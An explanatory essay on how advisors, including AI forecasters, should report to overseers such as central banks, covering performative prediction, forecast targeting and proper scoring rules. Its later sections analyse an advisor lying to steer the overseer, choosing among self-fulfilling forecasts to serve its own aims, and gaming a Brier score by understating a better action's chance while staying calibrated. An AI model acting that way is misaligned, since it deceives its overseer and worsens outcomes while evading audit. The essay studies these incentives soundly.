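# Should an AI advisor report forecasts, causes or recommended settings?

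## What are the three reports, and when do they say the same thing?

A person or institution trying to steer a quantity towards a target can ask an expert for one of three reports. An outcome forecast is an estimate of where the quantity will end up. A driver estimate is a measurement of the outside causes that move the quantity. A recommended setting is the position of the controls that the expert expects to bring the quantity to its target. Central banks have used all three for decades, and anyone can now ask an AI system for them. The choice affects whether the answer still holds once someone acts on it, how much the expert can steer events, and whether anyone can check the answer later.

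A central bank that wants inflation at 2 percent is an example of an overseer, because it chooses the controls and cares about the result. Inflation is its goal variable, and the interest rate is its control setting, or what economists call the policy instrument. Drivers are causes of inflation that the bank does not control, such as a cut in energy supply. Economists call these exogenous shocks. The advisor reports to the bank and may be its own staff, a panel of outside economists, a futures market or an AI.

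In practice the reports are mixed together. In *The Case for Forecast Targeting as a Monetary Policy Strategy*, the monetary economist Michael Woodford (2007) describes the Bank of England's stated procedure, which was to choose the interest rate so that projected inflation would be 2.0 percent eight quarters ahead. He calls this an oversimplification of what the Bank did. Until August 2004 the Bank based its published projections on a constant interest rate. In February 2004, with the rate at 4 percent, the projection showed inflation reaching 2 percent after two years and continuing to rise. Woodford points out that this projection was itself a reason to doubt the constant-rate assumption, since a committee looking at the same picture a year later would want to raise the rate. The Bank switched to assuming the path of rates that financial markets expected. The central banks of Norway and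 Sweden went further and began to publish forecasts of their own future rates.

The question "what will inflation be?" has no answer until somebody specifies what the bank will do. Strictly, an outcome forecast is the outcome expected given whatever the overseer (here, the bank) ends up doing. A conditional forecast gives an outcome for each named setting, such as the inflation expected at an interest rate of 4 percent and at 5 percent.

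The same parts also appear outside banking. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the essayist Scott Alexander (2026) lists the effect of police funding on crime among the policy questions that people can already ask AI forecasters. Suppose a city council wants no more than 2 burglaries a month per thousand homes. The council is the overseer and the AI is the advisor. The number of patrol cars is the control setting, and the drivers include unemployment and the resale price of stolen phones. The council could ask the AI how many burglaries to expect, how strong the outside pressures are this year, or how many cars to send out.

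### One driver, one control

A very small model is enough to compare the three. Let

Y = D − bS

where Y is the outcome, D the driver, S the setting, and b the strength of the control, meaning how far the outcome falls for each unit of S. Put D at 5, b at 0.5 and the target at 2. In the central bank's case, inflation would run at 5 percent with the interest rate at zero, and each point on the rate takes half a point off inflation. (In the council's case, each patrol car prevents half a burglary per thousand homes.)

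Suppose the rate stands at 4. An advisor who knows all this has three true things to report:

- the outcome forecast, if the bank leaves the rate alone, is 5 − 0.5 × 4 = 3;
- the driver estimate is 5;
- the recommended setting is (5 − 2) / 0.5 = 6, because 5 − 0.5 × 6 = 2.

An overseer who knows b can convert any of the three reports into the other two, so all three carry the same information. If the advisor forecasts 3 percent at a rate of 4, the bank adds back the 2 points that its rate takes off and gets a driver of 5. It then divides the 3-point gap between the driver and the 2 percent target by b, which is 0.5, to get a recommended rate of 6. If the advisor instead recommends 6, the advisor must expect 2 percent at that rate. A rate of 6 takes off 3 points, so the driver is 2 + 3 = 5.

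Converting from a forecast also requires both sides to know the reaction rule, which is how the overseer's setting depends on the report. The example assumed such a rule with the words "if the bank leaves the rate alone". Suppose instead the bank has announced that it will start from 4 and add two points for every point by which the forecast exceeds the target. A forecast of 3 would now lead the bank to set the rate at 6, which would bring inflation to 2, so the forecast would be wrong. A forecast of 2.5 would come true, because the bank would set the rate at 5 and inflation would be 5 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. This is a self-consistent forecast, one that is still right after the overseer has heard it and reacted. A bank that remembers its own rule can still work out the driver from it by adding back the 2.5 points that a rate of 5 removes, which gives 5. But if the bank then uses that knowledge to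 go straight to 6, it breaks the rule on which the advisor based the forecast, and the forecast is wrong. The information is equivalent only as long as the calculation already includes how the overseer will use it.

The model understates the difficulty of using driver estimates because it measures the driver in the same units as the outcome, so that D is the outcome at a setting of zero. A real advisor is more likely to report that gas supply has dropped by a tenth, and somebody then has to convert that drop into points of inflation. The conversion factor is a second number, in addition to b, that could also be wrong.

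### An overseer who misjudges its own control

Now suppose the bank wrongly believes that b is 0.75, which makes it think its interest rate has a 50% stronger effect than it does. The advisor reports the true driver, 5. The bank computes (5 − 2) / 0.75, sets the rate at 4, and expects inflation of 2. Inflation is actually 3, one point above the bank's target, even though the advisor made no error.

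If the same bank had been told the recommended setting, it would have set the rate to 6 and hit the target despite its false belief. A forecast leads to a result in between. If the bank is told that inflation will be 3 with the rate at 4, it tries to lower inflation by one point. It raises the rate by 1 / 0.75, or about 1.33, and ends up with inflation of 2.33.

| What the advisor reports | Rate set by a bank that knows b = 0.5 | Inflation | Rate set by a bank that believes b = 0.75 | Inflation |
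|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast: 3 if the rate stays at 4 | 6 | 2 | 5.33 | 2.33 |
| Driver: 5 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Recommended setting: 6 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 2 |

In general, if the true strength is b but the overseer believes it is b′, the overseer misses its target by (1 − b/b′) times the gap it has to close with its own arithmetic. A driver estimate leaves the bank the whole gap of 3 to close. A forecast at the current rate leaves a gap of 1, because it already includes the effect of the existing 4 points. A recommended setting leaves no gap. Underestimating the strength can be worse than overestimating it. A bank that believed b was 0.25 and was told the true driver would set the rate at 12 and push inflation to minus 1.

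The recommended setting is not necessarily the best report, because somebody still has to know b, and a recommendation only moves that burden onto the advisor. If the advisor is the one who thinks b is 0.75, it will recommend 4, and a bank that trusts it will get inflation of 3 that way instead. The choice depends on who better understands the control's effect, and often nobody understands it well. Cecchetti (1995), in *Inflation Indicators and Inflation Policy*, divided the central bank's job into similar steps: forecast prices in the absence of any immediate policy action, estimate what the instrument does to prices, then choose a rule. He found the effect of policy on inflation difficult to estimate, so a mistake as large as the one in the example, 0.75 for 0.5, is plausible. Forecasts were also imprecise. Between 1982 and 1994, one leading commercial forecaster's predictions of inflation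 a single quarter ahead had errors that implied a 90 percent confidence interval more than five percentage points wide.

### Circularity, manipulation, scorability

The three reports differ once the overseer's knowledge is imperfect or the advisor has interests of its own, and three tests show how.

A report is circular when it depends on the overseer's action and that action depends on the report. The test is whether the overseer's reaction makes the report wrong. In the model, a forecast of 3 stops being true as soon as the bank moves to 6. The driver is 5 whatever the bank does, and 6 is still the right setting after the bank has adopted it. The last two claims are somewhat less secure in messier cases, but they are the reason anyone looks beyond forecasts.

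An advisor manipulates when it chooses a report for its effect on events or on the advisor's own score, rather than for its accuracy. Suppose the advisor wants inflation at 1, and the bank knows b and believes the advisor. The advisor can report a driver of 6, a forecast of 4 at the current rate, or a recommended setting of 8. Each lie leads the bank to choose a setting of 8, and inflation ends up at 1. A trusting overseer is therefore equally exposed to all three, so any difference in safety must come from what the advisor gains by lying and the chance that someone finds out.

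That chance depends on scorability, meaning whether anybody can later compare the report with something observed. Inflation figures are eventually published, so a forecast that clearly states the interest rate it assumes is easy to score, provided the bank then sets that rate. A reported driver is harder to score. The bank in the example set its rate at 4 and saw inflation of 3. If it still believes b is 0.75, it will calculate that the driver must have been 3 + 0.75 × 4 = 6 and will mark down an honest advisor who reported 5. The bank learns little directly about a recommended setting unless it follows the recommendation.

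Marking also needs a formula, and the formula matters because an advisor who cares about its marks will answer to suit it. A proper scoring rule is one under which an honest report earns the best expected score. The best-known is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the result, where the result counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Low scores are good. Say the advisor privately thinks there is a 70 percent chance that inflation will exceed 3 percent:

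- if it reports 0.7, its expected score is 0.7 × (0.3)² + 0.3 × (0.7)² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21;
- if it exaggerates to 0.9, the expected score is 0.7 × (0.1)² + 0.3 × (0.9)² = 0.007 + 0.243 = 0.25, which is worse.

Lowering the report to 0.5 also gives an expected penalty of 0.25. In general, an advisor who believes p and reports r expects a penalty of p(1 − p) + (r − p)², which is smallest only when r = p. Many natural-looking formulas lack this property. If the penalty were the plain gap instead of its square, an advisor who believes 0.7 would expect 0.42 for reporting honestly and 0.30 for claiming to be certain. When the report is a quantity, such as next year's inflation rate, an advisor penalized by squared error does best by reporting the average value it expects.

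The guarantee holds only if the report does not affect the event. If it does, p depends on r, and the term p(1 − p) is no longer a constant. That term is smallest when the event is nearly certain or nearly impossible, so an advisor whose reports influence the overseer can improve its score by making the event more predictable, whether or not the overseer likes the result.

### From central banks to AI

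The question began as a dispute about what the US Federal Reserve should watch. In the late 1980s several of its governors proposed to steer by commodity prices and other market indicators, arguing that these gave early warning of inflation. Woodford (1994), in *Nonstandard Indicators for Monetary Policy*, objected that forecasting power was the wrong reason to choose an indicator. An indicator may track inflation because it measures the causes of inflation or because it reflects what traders expect. Supporters of the proposal preferred indicators that reflect expectations, while Woodford argued for those that measure causes. He used a model close to the one above, in which inflation is the sum of an indicator, a policy control and random noise. If the central bank responds perfectly to the indicator, it cancels the indicator's effect on inflation. The indicator then has no predictive power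 in the data, even though the bank should keep watching it.

Bernanke and Woodford then argued in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy* (1997) that a central bank cannot safely steer by private forecasts alone and needs a structural model, an account of how drivers and settings jointly produce the outcome. Economists had already proposed the third option, asking for the setting. In an essay for Cato Unbound (2009), the economist Scott Sumner traces it to his own proposal of 1989 and one by Kevin Dowd in 1994, both of which would have used a market to determine the setting.

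Those economists were thinking of markets and panels of professionals, but AI systems have now reached about the same standard on ordinary forecasting questions. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares AI bots with professional forecasters, and reports that its spring 2026 round had 173 bots and 297 scored questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in the latest comparison, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The latest gap is so small relative to the variation between questions that it is no evidence of a real difference (p = 0.935). The professionals still have some advantage as individuals, since four of them ranked above every individual bot.

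The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports a similar result on a second benchmark. Several systems are statistically level with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record at this kind of prediction. The institute last collected human forecasts in 2024 and extrapolated from them to make the comparison, so the Metaculus result is stronger evidence.

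AI also makes forecasts cheaper and faster to get. A team of superforecasters takes weeks and charges thousands of dollars, as Alexander notes, whereas an AI forecaster will answer any question immediately. An overseer can therefore consult one before every decision, and its forecasts then start to change the outcomes they predict.

All these results concern outcome forecasts, the report most exposed to circularity. There is little evidence on the other two. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones, apparently because they did not quite understand the idea of a conditional. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought the systems still fell short of the best human forecasters on such questions. The institute is also using *Freeciv*,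 a strategy game, to study causal questions, because a researcher can reload a saved game, change one decision and watch what follows, which a central bank cannot do with a real economy.

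## Why does a forecast of the outcome lose its information when the overseer acts on it?

In a 1928 thesis, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because people who hear a forecast can act in ways that make it wrong. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) lists Robert Merton and Herbert Simon among the later writers who treated this as a central problem for social science. Even an honest advisor whose only goal is accuracy faces this problem, and this section assumes such an advisor.

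A forecast can be self-defeating, preventing the outcome it predicts, or self-fulfilling, helping to cause it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives a hospital example of each. In the self-defeating case, a model flags a discharged patient as likely to return, so the hospital arranges follow-up care and the patient stays well. In the self-fulfilling case, a model gives a patient a high chance of dying, so the doctors withdraw life-saving treatment. The patient then dies, which makes the forecast look successful.

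### When can a public forecast still come true?

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Simon, in a paper on election polls the same year, answered Morgenstern with a theorem about whether some forecast would remain correct after everyone had heard it and reacted. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, write the outcome as a function R of the forecast F, so a correct public forecast is any number for which R(F) = F.

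An election shows why there is usually a forecast that matches the result even after it is announced. A candidate's share of the vote lies between 0 and 100 percent. If the pollster announces 0, the true share cannot be lower than the forecast, and if the pollster announces 100, it cannot be higher. If the vote responds without sudden jumps as the announced figure rises from 0 to 100, the share and the forecast must be equal at some point. The theorem therefore requires only that the outcome has limits and responds continuously to the forecast.

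Without continuity, there may be no correct forecast. Suppose the central bank from the earlier example, with a driver of 5 and a control strength of 0.5, follows a cruder rule, leaving its rate at 4 if the inflation forecast is 2.5 or less and raising it to 6 otherwise. Any forecast up to 2.5 then leads to inflation of 3, and any higher forecast leads to inflation of 2, so the advisor is wrong whatever it announces.

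Self-fulfilling forecasts create the opposite problem, because more than one forecast can be correct. A bank might have a 5 percent chance of failing if its depositors stay calm and a 95 percent chance if they rush to withdraw, which they do whenever the published chance of failure is above 50 percent. Forecasts of 5 percent and 95 percent would then both be correct and earn the same expected Brier score, so an advisor with its own aims could choose whichever one served those aims. A regulator who reads "95 percent" learns that a run is coming, but cannot tell whether the bank was sound beforehand.

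*Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) notes that some authors think the theorem rarely applies, because real social behavior is so unlike the continuous reactions it assumes. This objection is fairly weak for central banks. In the example, a bank that moves its rate in quarter-point steps makes inflation jump by only an eighth of a point, so the best forecast would be slightly wrong at worst. Jordan's *On the predictability of economic events* (1980) shows a more serious limit, using a general model of exchange under uncertainty. Even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

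Perdomo shows that an advisor can avoid the need for continuity by randomizing. He requires forecasts to be calibrated, meaning that outcomes match a given forecast on average over all the times the advisor makes it. In the crude-rule example, the advisor could toss a coin each time to choose between announcing 2.50 and 2.51. Half the time the bank holds its rate and inflation is 3, and half the time it raises its rate and inflation is 2. Inflation averages 2.5, so the two nearly identical forecasts are calibrated when grouped together. Perdomo also proves that an advisor can find such forecasts from data, without knowing in advance how people react. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so halving it takes four times as much data.

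Yet these calibrated forecasts are nearly useless to the bank. Each one misses by about half a point, and the advisor would announce roughly 2.5 for any driver between 4.5 and 5.5, changing only how often it picks the higher number. Perdomo's second result shows more generally that a forecaster can pass every calibration test and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. Morgenstern was wrong that public forecasts must fail, but a forecast can be correct and contain almost no information about the causes the overseer has to counteract.

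### A stronger reaction leaves less to read

The loss of information also occurs when the bank reacts smoothly. Let the bank set its rate by the rule

S = 4 + k(F − 2)

where F is the inflation forecast and k is the number of points the bank adds to its rate for each point by which the forecast exceeds the target of 2. Inflation is still D − 0.5S. A self-consistent forecast has to equal the inflation that results from it, and solving for F gives

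F = 2 + (D − 4) / (1 + 0.5k).

The 4 in D − 4 is the value of the driver at which a rate of 4 would already produce inflation of 2. As k grows, so does the denominator, and the forecast moves towards 2 whatever the driver is.

| Strength of reaction, k | Forecast if the driver is 5 | Forecast if the driver is 6 | Change in forecast per point of driver | Error in the inferred driver if the forecast is off by 0.1 |
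|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 18 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 0.1 | 1 |

Every forecast in the table is correct. With k at 18, the bank also does its job well, since inflation ends up at 2.1 instead of 3. But the bank can learn about the driver only from the part of the driver's effect that it doesn't cancel, and a good policy cancels nearly all of that effect.

A little noise in the forecast is then enough to hide the driver. Suppose the driver is 5 and a rounding error turns a forecast of 2.1 into 2.2. With k at 18, the bank sets its rate at 7.6 instead of 5.8, and inflation is 1.2 instead of 2.1. If the bank tried to work out the driver from the forecast, it would get 6 instead of 5.

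The bank knows its own rule, so it can work backward from the forecast to the driver, as it did earlier with a forecast of 2.5. If the advisor misjudges the driver, this recovers the advisor's estimate without adding to the error. It magnifies only errors that enter after the bank's reaction has compressed the signal, such as rounding, the extra return that traders demand for bearing risk, or an advisor's wrong guess about k. With k at 2, a rounding error of 0.1 shifts the answer by only 0.2. The forecast therefore loses little information when the reaction is moderate and known to both sides, but a lot when it is strong or uncertain.

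Knowing the rule matters to the advisor as well. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know the whole reaction, including how far people will believe the forecast. If an advisor ignored a reaction of k = 18 and announced 3, the bank would set its rate at 22 and inflation would be minus 6. Trial and error works if the reaction is weak. With k at 1, an advisor who first announced 3 and then always announced the last outcome would announce 2.5, 2.75 and 2.625, approaching the correct 2.67. With k at 2, the announcements would alternate between 3 and 2 forever, and with k above 2, the errors would grow.

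Palacio-Vera is more hopeful about public forecasts of what crowds will do. He models people who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, such as drivers who avoid a road they expect to be jammed, and who revise their expectations after each mistake. If the group has enough such people, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster does not know how much people believe it. But a central bank is a single large actor, and its reaction may be much stronger than a crowd's.

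The same compression misleads anyone who studies the historical record. Woodford's 1994 warning about indicators that policy already uses applied to the Fed at the time. Marvin Goodfriend, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, had found that the Fed had relied heavily on the gap between interest rates of different maturities for at least a decade. If that gap now seemed to predict inflation poorly, the Fed's own use of it might be the reason. Woodford argued against simply continuing to respond to the gap as before, because nobody could say exactly what the existing response was and because adding a new indicator would change the best response to the old ones.

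### What happens when a bank targets private forecasts?

So far the bank has kept k fixed. But a bank that wants inflation at exactly 2 has a reason to change it, and Woodford showed that this leads to a chase with no end. In the running example, with the driver at 5, it goes like this:

1. The bank ignores the forecast, so k is 0 and the advisor forecasts 3. The bank notices that it could hit its target by adding 2 points to its rate for each point of excess inflation in the forecast.
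2. The bank adopts k = 2. The advisor takes this into account and forecasts 2.5. Half a point of excess now indicates a full point of outside pressure, so the bank would do better with k = 4.
3. The bank adopts k = 4. The advisor forecasts 2.33, and the bank would do better with k = 6.

Whatever k the advisor expects, the bank does best by choosing k + 2. An equilibrium would require a k that the advisor expects and the bank wants to keep, but no number equals itself plus 2, so no equilibrium exists. In Woodford's version, inflation is s + u plus noise, where s is a signal that only the forecaster sees and u is the bank's policy. If the bank sets u = −λf in response to a forecast f, an honest forecaster reports f = s / (1 + λ). The bank can then recover s by multiplying f by 1 + λ, so it wants to use 1 + λ as its response coefficient instead of λ.

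Strict targeting means adjusting policy until the forecast is always exactly 2. But if the forecast is 2 for every driver, the bank sees the same number whether it should set its rate at 4 or at 6. The forecast can stay on target only if the bank responds to the driver, and the bank was relying on the forecast to find out what the driver is. Robert Hall and Gregory Mankiw had suggested that the Fed could eliminate movements in the consensus forecast, but Woodford observed that no choice of λ would achieve this in his model.

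Bernanke and Woodford extended the argument in 1997 to a more realistic economy, in which prices adjust slowly and shocks hit both demand and supply. They found that strict targeting of private forecasts was still typically inconsistent with any rational expectations equilibrium, in which forecasters correctly anticipate policy and the bank acts on their forecasts as planned. Policies close to strict targeting were also likely to have undesirable properties.

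A bank can end the chase by committing to one value of k and accepting that it will miss its target slightly. A very large k makes the miss very small. Woodford disliked this approach because it gives the forecaster "extreme power over the economy" and relies on the forecaster never finding it rational to use that power. The rounding error above shows that the forecaster could also use it by accident.

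Looser rules have a different problem, which is that several outcomes may be consistent with the same rule. In another of Woodford's models, the bank wants to offset changes in the public's demand for money, which it cannot observe directly. It watches the gap between one-period and two-period interest rates and expands the money supply when the shorter rate is higher. A mild response dampens swings in output and prices. A strong one opens a loop:

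- people come to expect inflation, for no good reason;
- this expectation lifts short-term rates above longer-term ones;
- the bank takes the gap as a sign that people want more money, and creates it;
- the new money causes the inflation that people expected.

The loop becomes possible once the bank's response passes a threshold of 2(1 + γ), where γ is the sensitivity of money demand to interest rates. In Woodford's numerical example γ is 1, so the threshold is 4. His formulas imply that a response just below 4 would remove only about 40 percent of the fluctuations in that example, so the bank would have to stop well short of its goal. Above the threshold, the fluctuations can be arbitrarily large. If the bank responded to output instead, it could respond as strongly as it liked without creating the loop, because output in this model reflects the shock directly, not only through expectations.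 Bernanke and Woodford found that economies with more general forecast-based rules are particularly prone to this kind of indeterminacy.

Woodford thought that a central bank could not dismiss these results in the way that economists resolve a similar paradox in finance. In that paradox, due to Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz, nobody can profit from private information because prices already reveal it. The usual resolution is that real prices reveal information only imperfectly. But forecasters have no reason to make their published forecasts deliberately imprecise, and a proposal to set policy by forecasts assumes that the bank can see them.

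In *Bernanke and Woodford on Targeting the Forecast* (2011), the economist Bill Woolsey objected to a different assumption, that every forecaster has the true model and true information. If Bernanke and Woodford were right about this, the bank could hire one of the forecasters. But forecasters disagree and nobody knows the true model, so Woolsey wanted the bank to combine its own forecast with private ones. This is a fair criticism of the exact non-existence result, which depends on a forecaster who reads the driver perfectly. It still does not make strict targeting workable, because disagreement and error add noise, and a bank that reacts strongly to forecasts can tolerate very little noise.

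The two sides also disagree less than the dispute suggests. As Woolsey notes, Bernanke and Woodford had little complaint with the economist Lars Svensson's proposal, under which the bank uses a structural model and its own data to find the policy that puts its own forecast on target. They objected to the bank using private forecasts as its source of information, not to those forecasts being on target as a result of good policy. As Woodford described in 2007, the central banks best known for steering by forecasts, including those of Sweden and New Zealand, construct their own projections.

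### Prices that trigger a rescue

In the smooth examples, forecasts move closer to the target but keep their order, so a worse driver still produces a higher forecast. When the overseer makes a yes-or-no decision, even the order can disappear. *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) analyzes a company board that watches the share price to decide whether to replace the chief executive.

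To put numbers on their example, suppose replacing the executive adds 20 to any firm's value. Doing so has a personal downside for the directors, so they act only if the firm would otherwise be worth less than 100. Traders know this and expect the board to act at a firm worth 90, so its shares trade at 110. A firm already worth 110 also trades at 110, because traders expect the board to leave it alone. A board that sees a price of 110 therefore cannot tell which firm it has. Traders will have mispriced one of the two whatever the board does at that price, since the better firm will be worth 130 if the board acts and the worse firm will be worth only 90 if it does not.

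The board can solve this with its own information. If its private estimate of the firm's value is never off by more than 10, it can distinguish 90 from 110 and then read the exact value from the price. If the estimate can be off by more than 10, the board can no longer replace exactly the executives it wants to. Bond and colleagues prove that there is no equilibrium when the board's information is sufficiently poor. They interpret this as a breakdown of trade in which dealers refuse to quote prices. When the board's information is barely good enough, there can also be a second kind of equilibrium, in which the board intervenes too often.

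Even when traders know the firm's condition perfectly, the board still needs its own information to interpret the price, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to replace expertise with a market or an AI forecaster. Bond and colleagues suggest some aids, including a market in a security that pays out if the board intervenes. In the example, if the share price was 110 and the security's price showed that a replacement was almost certain, the board could tell that the firm was the one worth 90. The share price is ambiguous only when intervention raises the value of the shares. If intervention lowers it, as when a bank regulator forces a fire sale to protect depositors, a lower price always means a worse firm, and the board or regulator can judge the firm's condition directly from the price.

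### Evidence from markets and medicine

Central banks and traders watch each other. *Central Bank Forward Guidance and the Signal Value of Market Prices* (Morris and Shin, 2018) calls this the reflection problem, after Paul Samuelson's comparison with a monkey that reacts to its own image in a mirror. In the paper's model, each trader has some private information about the economy and also hears a shared market story. The central bank bases policy on both the average action of traders and its own surveys. Traders want to match the bank's decision, so the more the bank follows the market, the more each trader sets aside private information and follows the shared story.

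With Morris and Shin's illustrative parameters, traders put a weight of 0.67 on their private information if the bank ignores the market. A bank that can commit to a policy in advance does best by putting a weight of 0.63 on the market, which lowers traders' weight on private information to 0.42. A bank that cannot commit puts a weight of 0.71 on the market, and the market becomes less informative because traders' weight on private information falls to 0.36. If the bank followed only the market, traders would ignore their private information completely. These results come from a model, not from measurements, but they suggest that it is sensible to give a market forecast some weight without relying on it entirely.

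The field evidence is suggestive. Morris and Shin point to inflation swaps, contracts whose prices indicate how much inflation traders expect. Especially after 2014, swap rates began to move in lockstep with ordinary bond yields, as they would if traders were pricing in the central bank's response. Investors looking for bond-like income could also have produced this pattern, and Morris and Shin leave the question open. In *Can more public information raise uncertainty?*, Ehrmann, Gaballo and colleagues (2019) compared countries and found that government bond yields generally respond less to economic news when central banks give guidance about future rates. The exception was guidance tied to a date in the near future, which made yields respond more. Both findings cover only one direction of the feedback between traders and central banks, namely how traders react when a bank announces its plans.

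A Federal Reserve staff paper makes a much more favorable case for market forecasts. Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026), in *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets*, studied Kalshi, a US exchange where people bet on inflation, unemployment and the Fed's own decisions. They found that:

- about 150 days before a Fed meeting, the market's average error in predicting the interest rate was very similar to that of professional forecasters surveyed by the New York Fed;
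- on the day before a meeting, its central forecast had been right every time since 2022, significantly better than interest-rate futures;
- it beat the Bloomberg consensus of economists on headline inflation by a statistically significant margin, and roughly matched it on unemployment and on core inflation, which leaves out food and energy.

Diercks and colleagues recommend these prices to policymakers as a continuously updated benchmark. Their results show that the market is accurate, but the theory predicts this for a self-consistent forecast. A perfect record on the eve of Fed meetings shows that traders understand the Fed. The Fed can use that record to check whether its message has got through, but it learns little from it about where rates should be. When two Fed governors made remarks that hinted at a cut in July 2025, the market's probability of one rose to 25 percent, and it would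 be odd for the Fed to treat that rise as independent support for cutting. The Fed can rely more safely on the inflation contracts, because they mostly concern the next official release, and a rate change takes far longer than that to affect inflation. A forecast of inflation a year or two ahead is harder to use, because the Fed can still change the outcome.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model can make a group of patients worse off and still predict well after doctors start using it. In an invented example, doctors give everyone a harsh treatment, and 60 percent of patients in group A and 40 percent in group B survive. A new model predicts both figures correctly. Doctors decide that a 40 percent chance does not justify the treatment and stop giving it to group B, whose survival drops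 to 20 percent. The model still ranks group A above group B, and the gap between them has doubled, so a hospital that checks only the ranking will conclude that the model works better than before.

A calibration check would expose the change at first, because the model predicted 40 percent survival and only 20 percent survived. But van Amsterdam and colleagues show that good calibration does not guarantee that a model is useful. If a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors adopt it, patients with a given prediction fare the same as before, so using the model has made no difference to them. In the example, the hospital might correct the error by retraining the model on its new records. The model would then predict 20 percent survival for group B, doctors would have even more reason to withhold treatment, and 20 percent would survive. The forecast would now be self-consistent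 and perfectly calibrated, but the records would contain no recent group B patients who had received the treatment.

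## Does it help to forecast the outcome separately for each possible setting?

The doctors who stopped treating group B had a model that predicted the group's 40 percent survival rate with treatment, but not the 20 percent rate without it. A conditional forecast would have included both rates, because it gives the outcome for each option open to the overseer.

For the central bank in the running example, where the driver is 5 and each point on the interest rate takes half a point off inflation, a conditional forecast is a short menu:

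| If the bank sets its rate at | Inflation will be |
|---|---|
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 2 |

The bank wants 2 percent, so it sets its rate at 6. Its decision determines which row applies but doesn't change the forecast in any row. The advisor doesn't have to guess how strongly the bank will react, so it avoids endlessly revising its forecast as the bank's rule responds to each revision.

The menu also helps a bank that misjudges how strongly its rate affects inflation. A bank that thought b was 0.75 missed its target by a full point when it was told the true driver, but with the menu it only has to find the row with 2 percent inflation. It can also correct its belief, because inflation falls by half a point between rows for each point added to the rate, so b must be 0.5 and the driver must be 3 + 0.5 × 4 = 5. Two rows are enough to work this out if the relationship is a straight line.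 Faust and Leeper (2005), in *Forecasts and Inflation Reports*, derive the same result for modest policy changes in a much more general model. To produce the menu, however, the advisor has to know what would happen at rates the bank may never have tried.

### What belongs in the condition?

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, work out when conditioning removes the circularity. In one example, policymakers order social distancing if the forecast chance of a large COVID-19 outbreak is above 50 percent, and distancing always prevents a large outbreak. Any single forecast is wrong, because a forecast above 50 percent leads to distancing, which prevents the outbreak, and a lower forecast leads to no distancing, so the outbreak happens. But the advisor can correctly forecast a large outbreak without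 distancing and no large outbreak with it, whatever the policymakers do.

The general requirement is that the forecast influences the outcome only through the variables named in the condition. Boeken and colleagues call the outcome "forecast-invariant" when its probability, given the action, is the same whatever the advisor announces, and in that case there is exactly one correct forecast. They also prove that if we know only which variables influence which, a correct forecast is guaranteed to exist only when the forecast meets this requirement.

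A published menu can easily fail this test. Wage negotiators who read that inflation will be 3 percent at the current interest rate may demand larger raises, which might add 0.2 points to inflation at every interest rate. The first row would then be wrong even if the bank left its rate at 4 percent. The advisor could forecast inflation for each combination of interest rate and wage growth, but every added variable multiplies the number of rows. Keeping the menu private would be simpler, though central banks publish forecasts partly to influence expectations.

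### Only one row is ever tested

After the bank sets its rate at 6, we can see whether inflation was 2, but not what it would have been at a rate of 4. Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that this gives an advisor a reason to lie. In an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt from them, an overseer has two possible actions, which succeed with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, and takes the one with the higher forecast chance of success. The advisor's score is the negative of the Brier penalty, so higher is better.

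- If the advisor honestly reports 0.5 and 0.25, the overseer takes the first action. The expected score is −0.5 × (0.5)² − 0.5 × (0.5)² = −0.25.
- If the advisor reports 0.2 and 0.25, the overseer takes the second action. The expected score is −0.25 × (0.75)² − 0.75 × (0.25)², or about −0.19.

The advisor improves its score by understating how likely the better action is to succeed, and this halves the overseer's chance of success. The score improves because the p(1 − p) term in the Brier score is smaller for an action that usually fails than for one that succeeds half the time. The lie is also hard to catch, because an auditor can check forecasts only for the actions taken. The forecast of 0.25 for the second action is exactly right, so the advisor would look perfectly calibrated.

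The advisor has more reason to lie as the second action becomes less likely to succeed. If that action succeeded only 1 percent of the time, the advisor would score about −0.01 by steering the overseer to it. But if the two actions succeeded with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the advisor would score −0.09 by being honest and −0.25 by steering the overseer to the worse action, so it would have no reason to lie. The incentive to lie is strongest when the outcome of the overseer's best option is uncertain and the outcome of a poor option is predictable.

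The tested forecast has been accurate so far, but under other decision rules it can be wrong too. Suppose the first action succeeds half the time and the second a tenth of the time, and the overseer takes the second if its forecast is at least 0.2 and the first otherwise, perhaps because the second is much cheaper. If the advisor is honest, the overseer takes the first action and the advisor's expected score is −0.25. If the advisor reports 0.2 for the second action, the overseer takes that one, and the expected score is −0.1 × (0.8)² − 0.9 × (0.2)² = −0.10, even though the forecast is twice the true probability.

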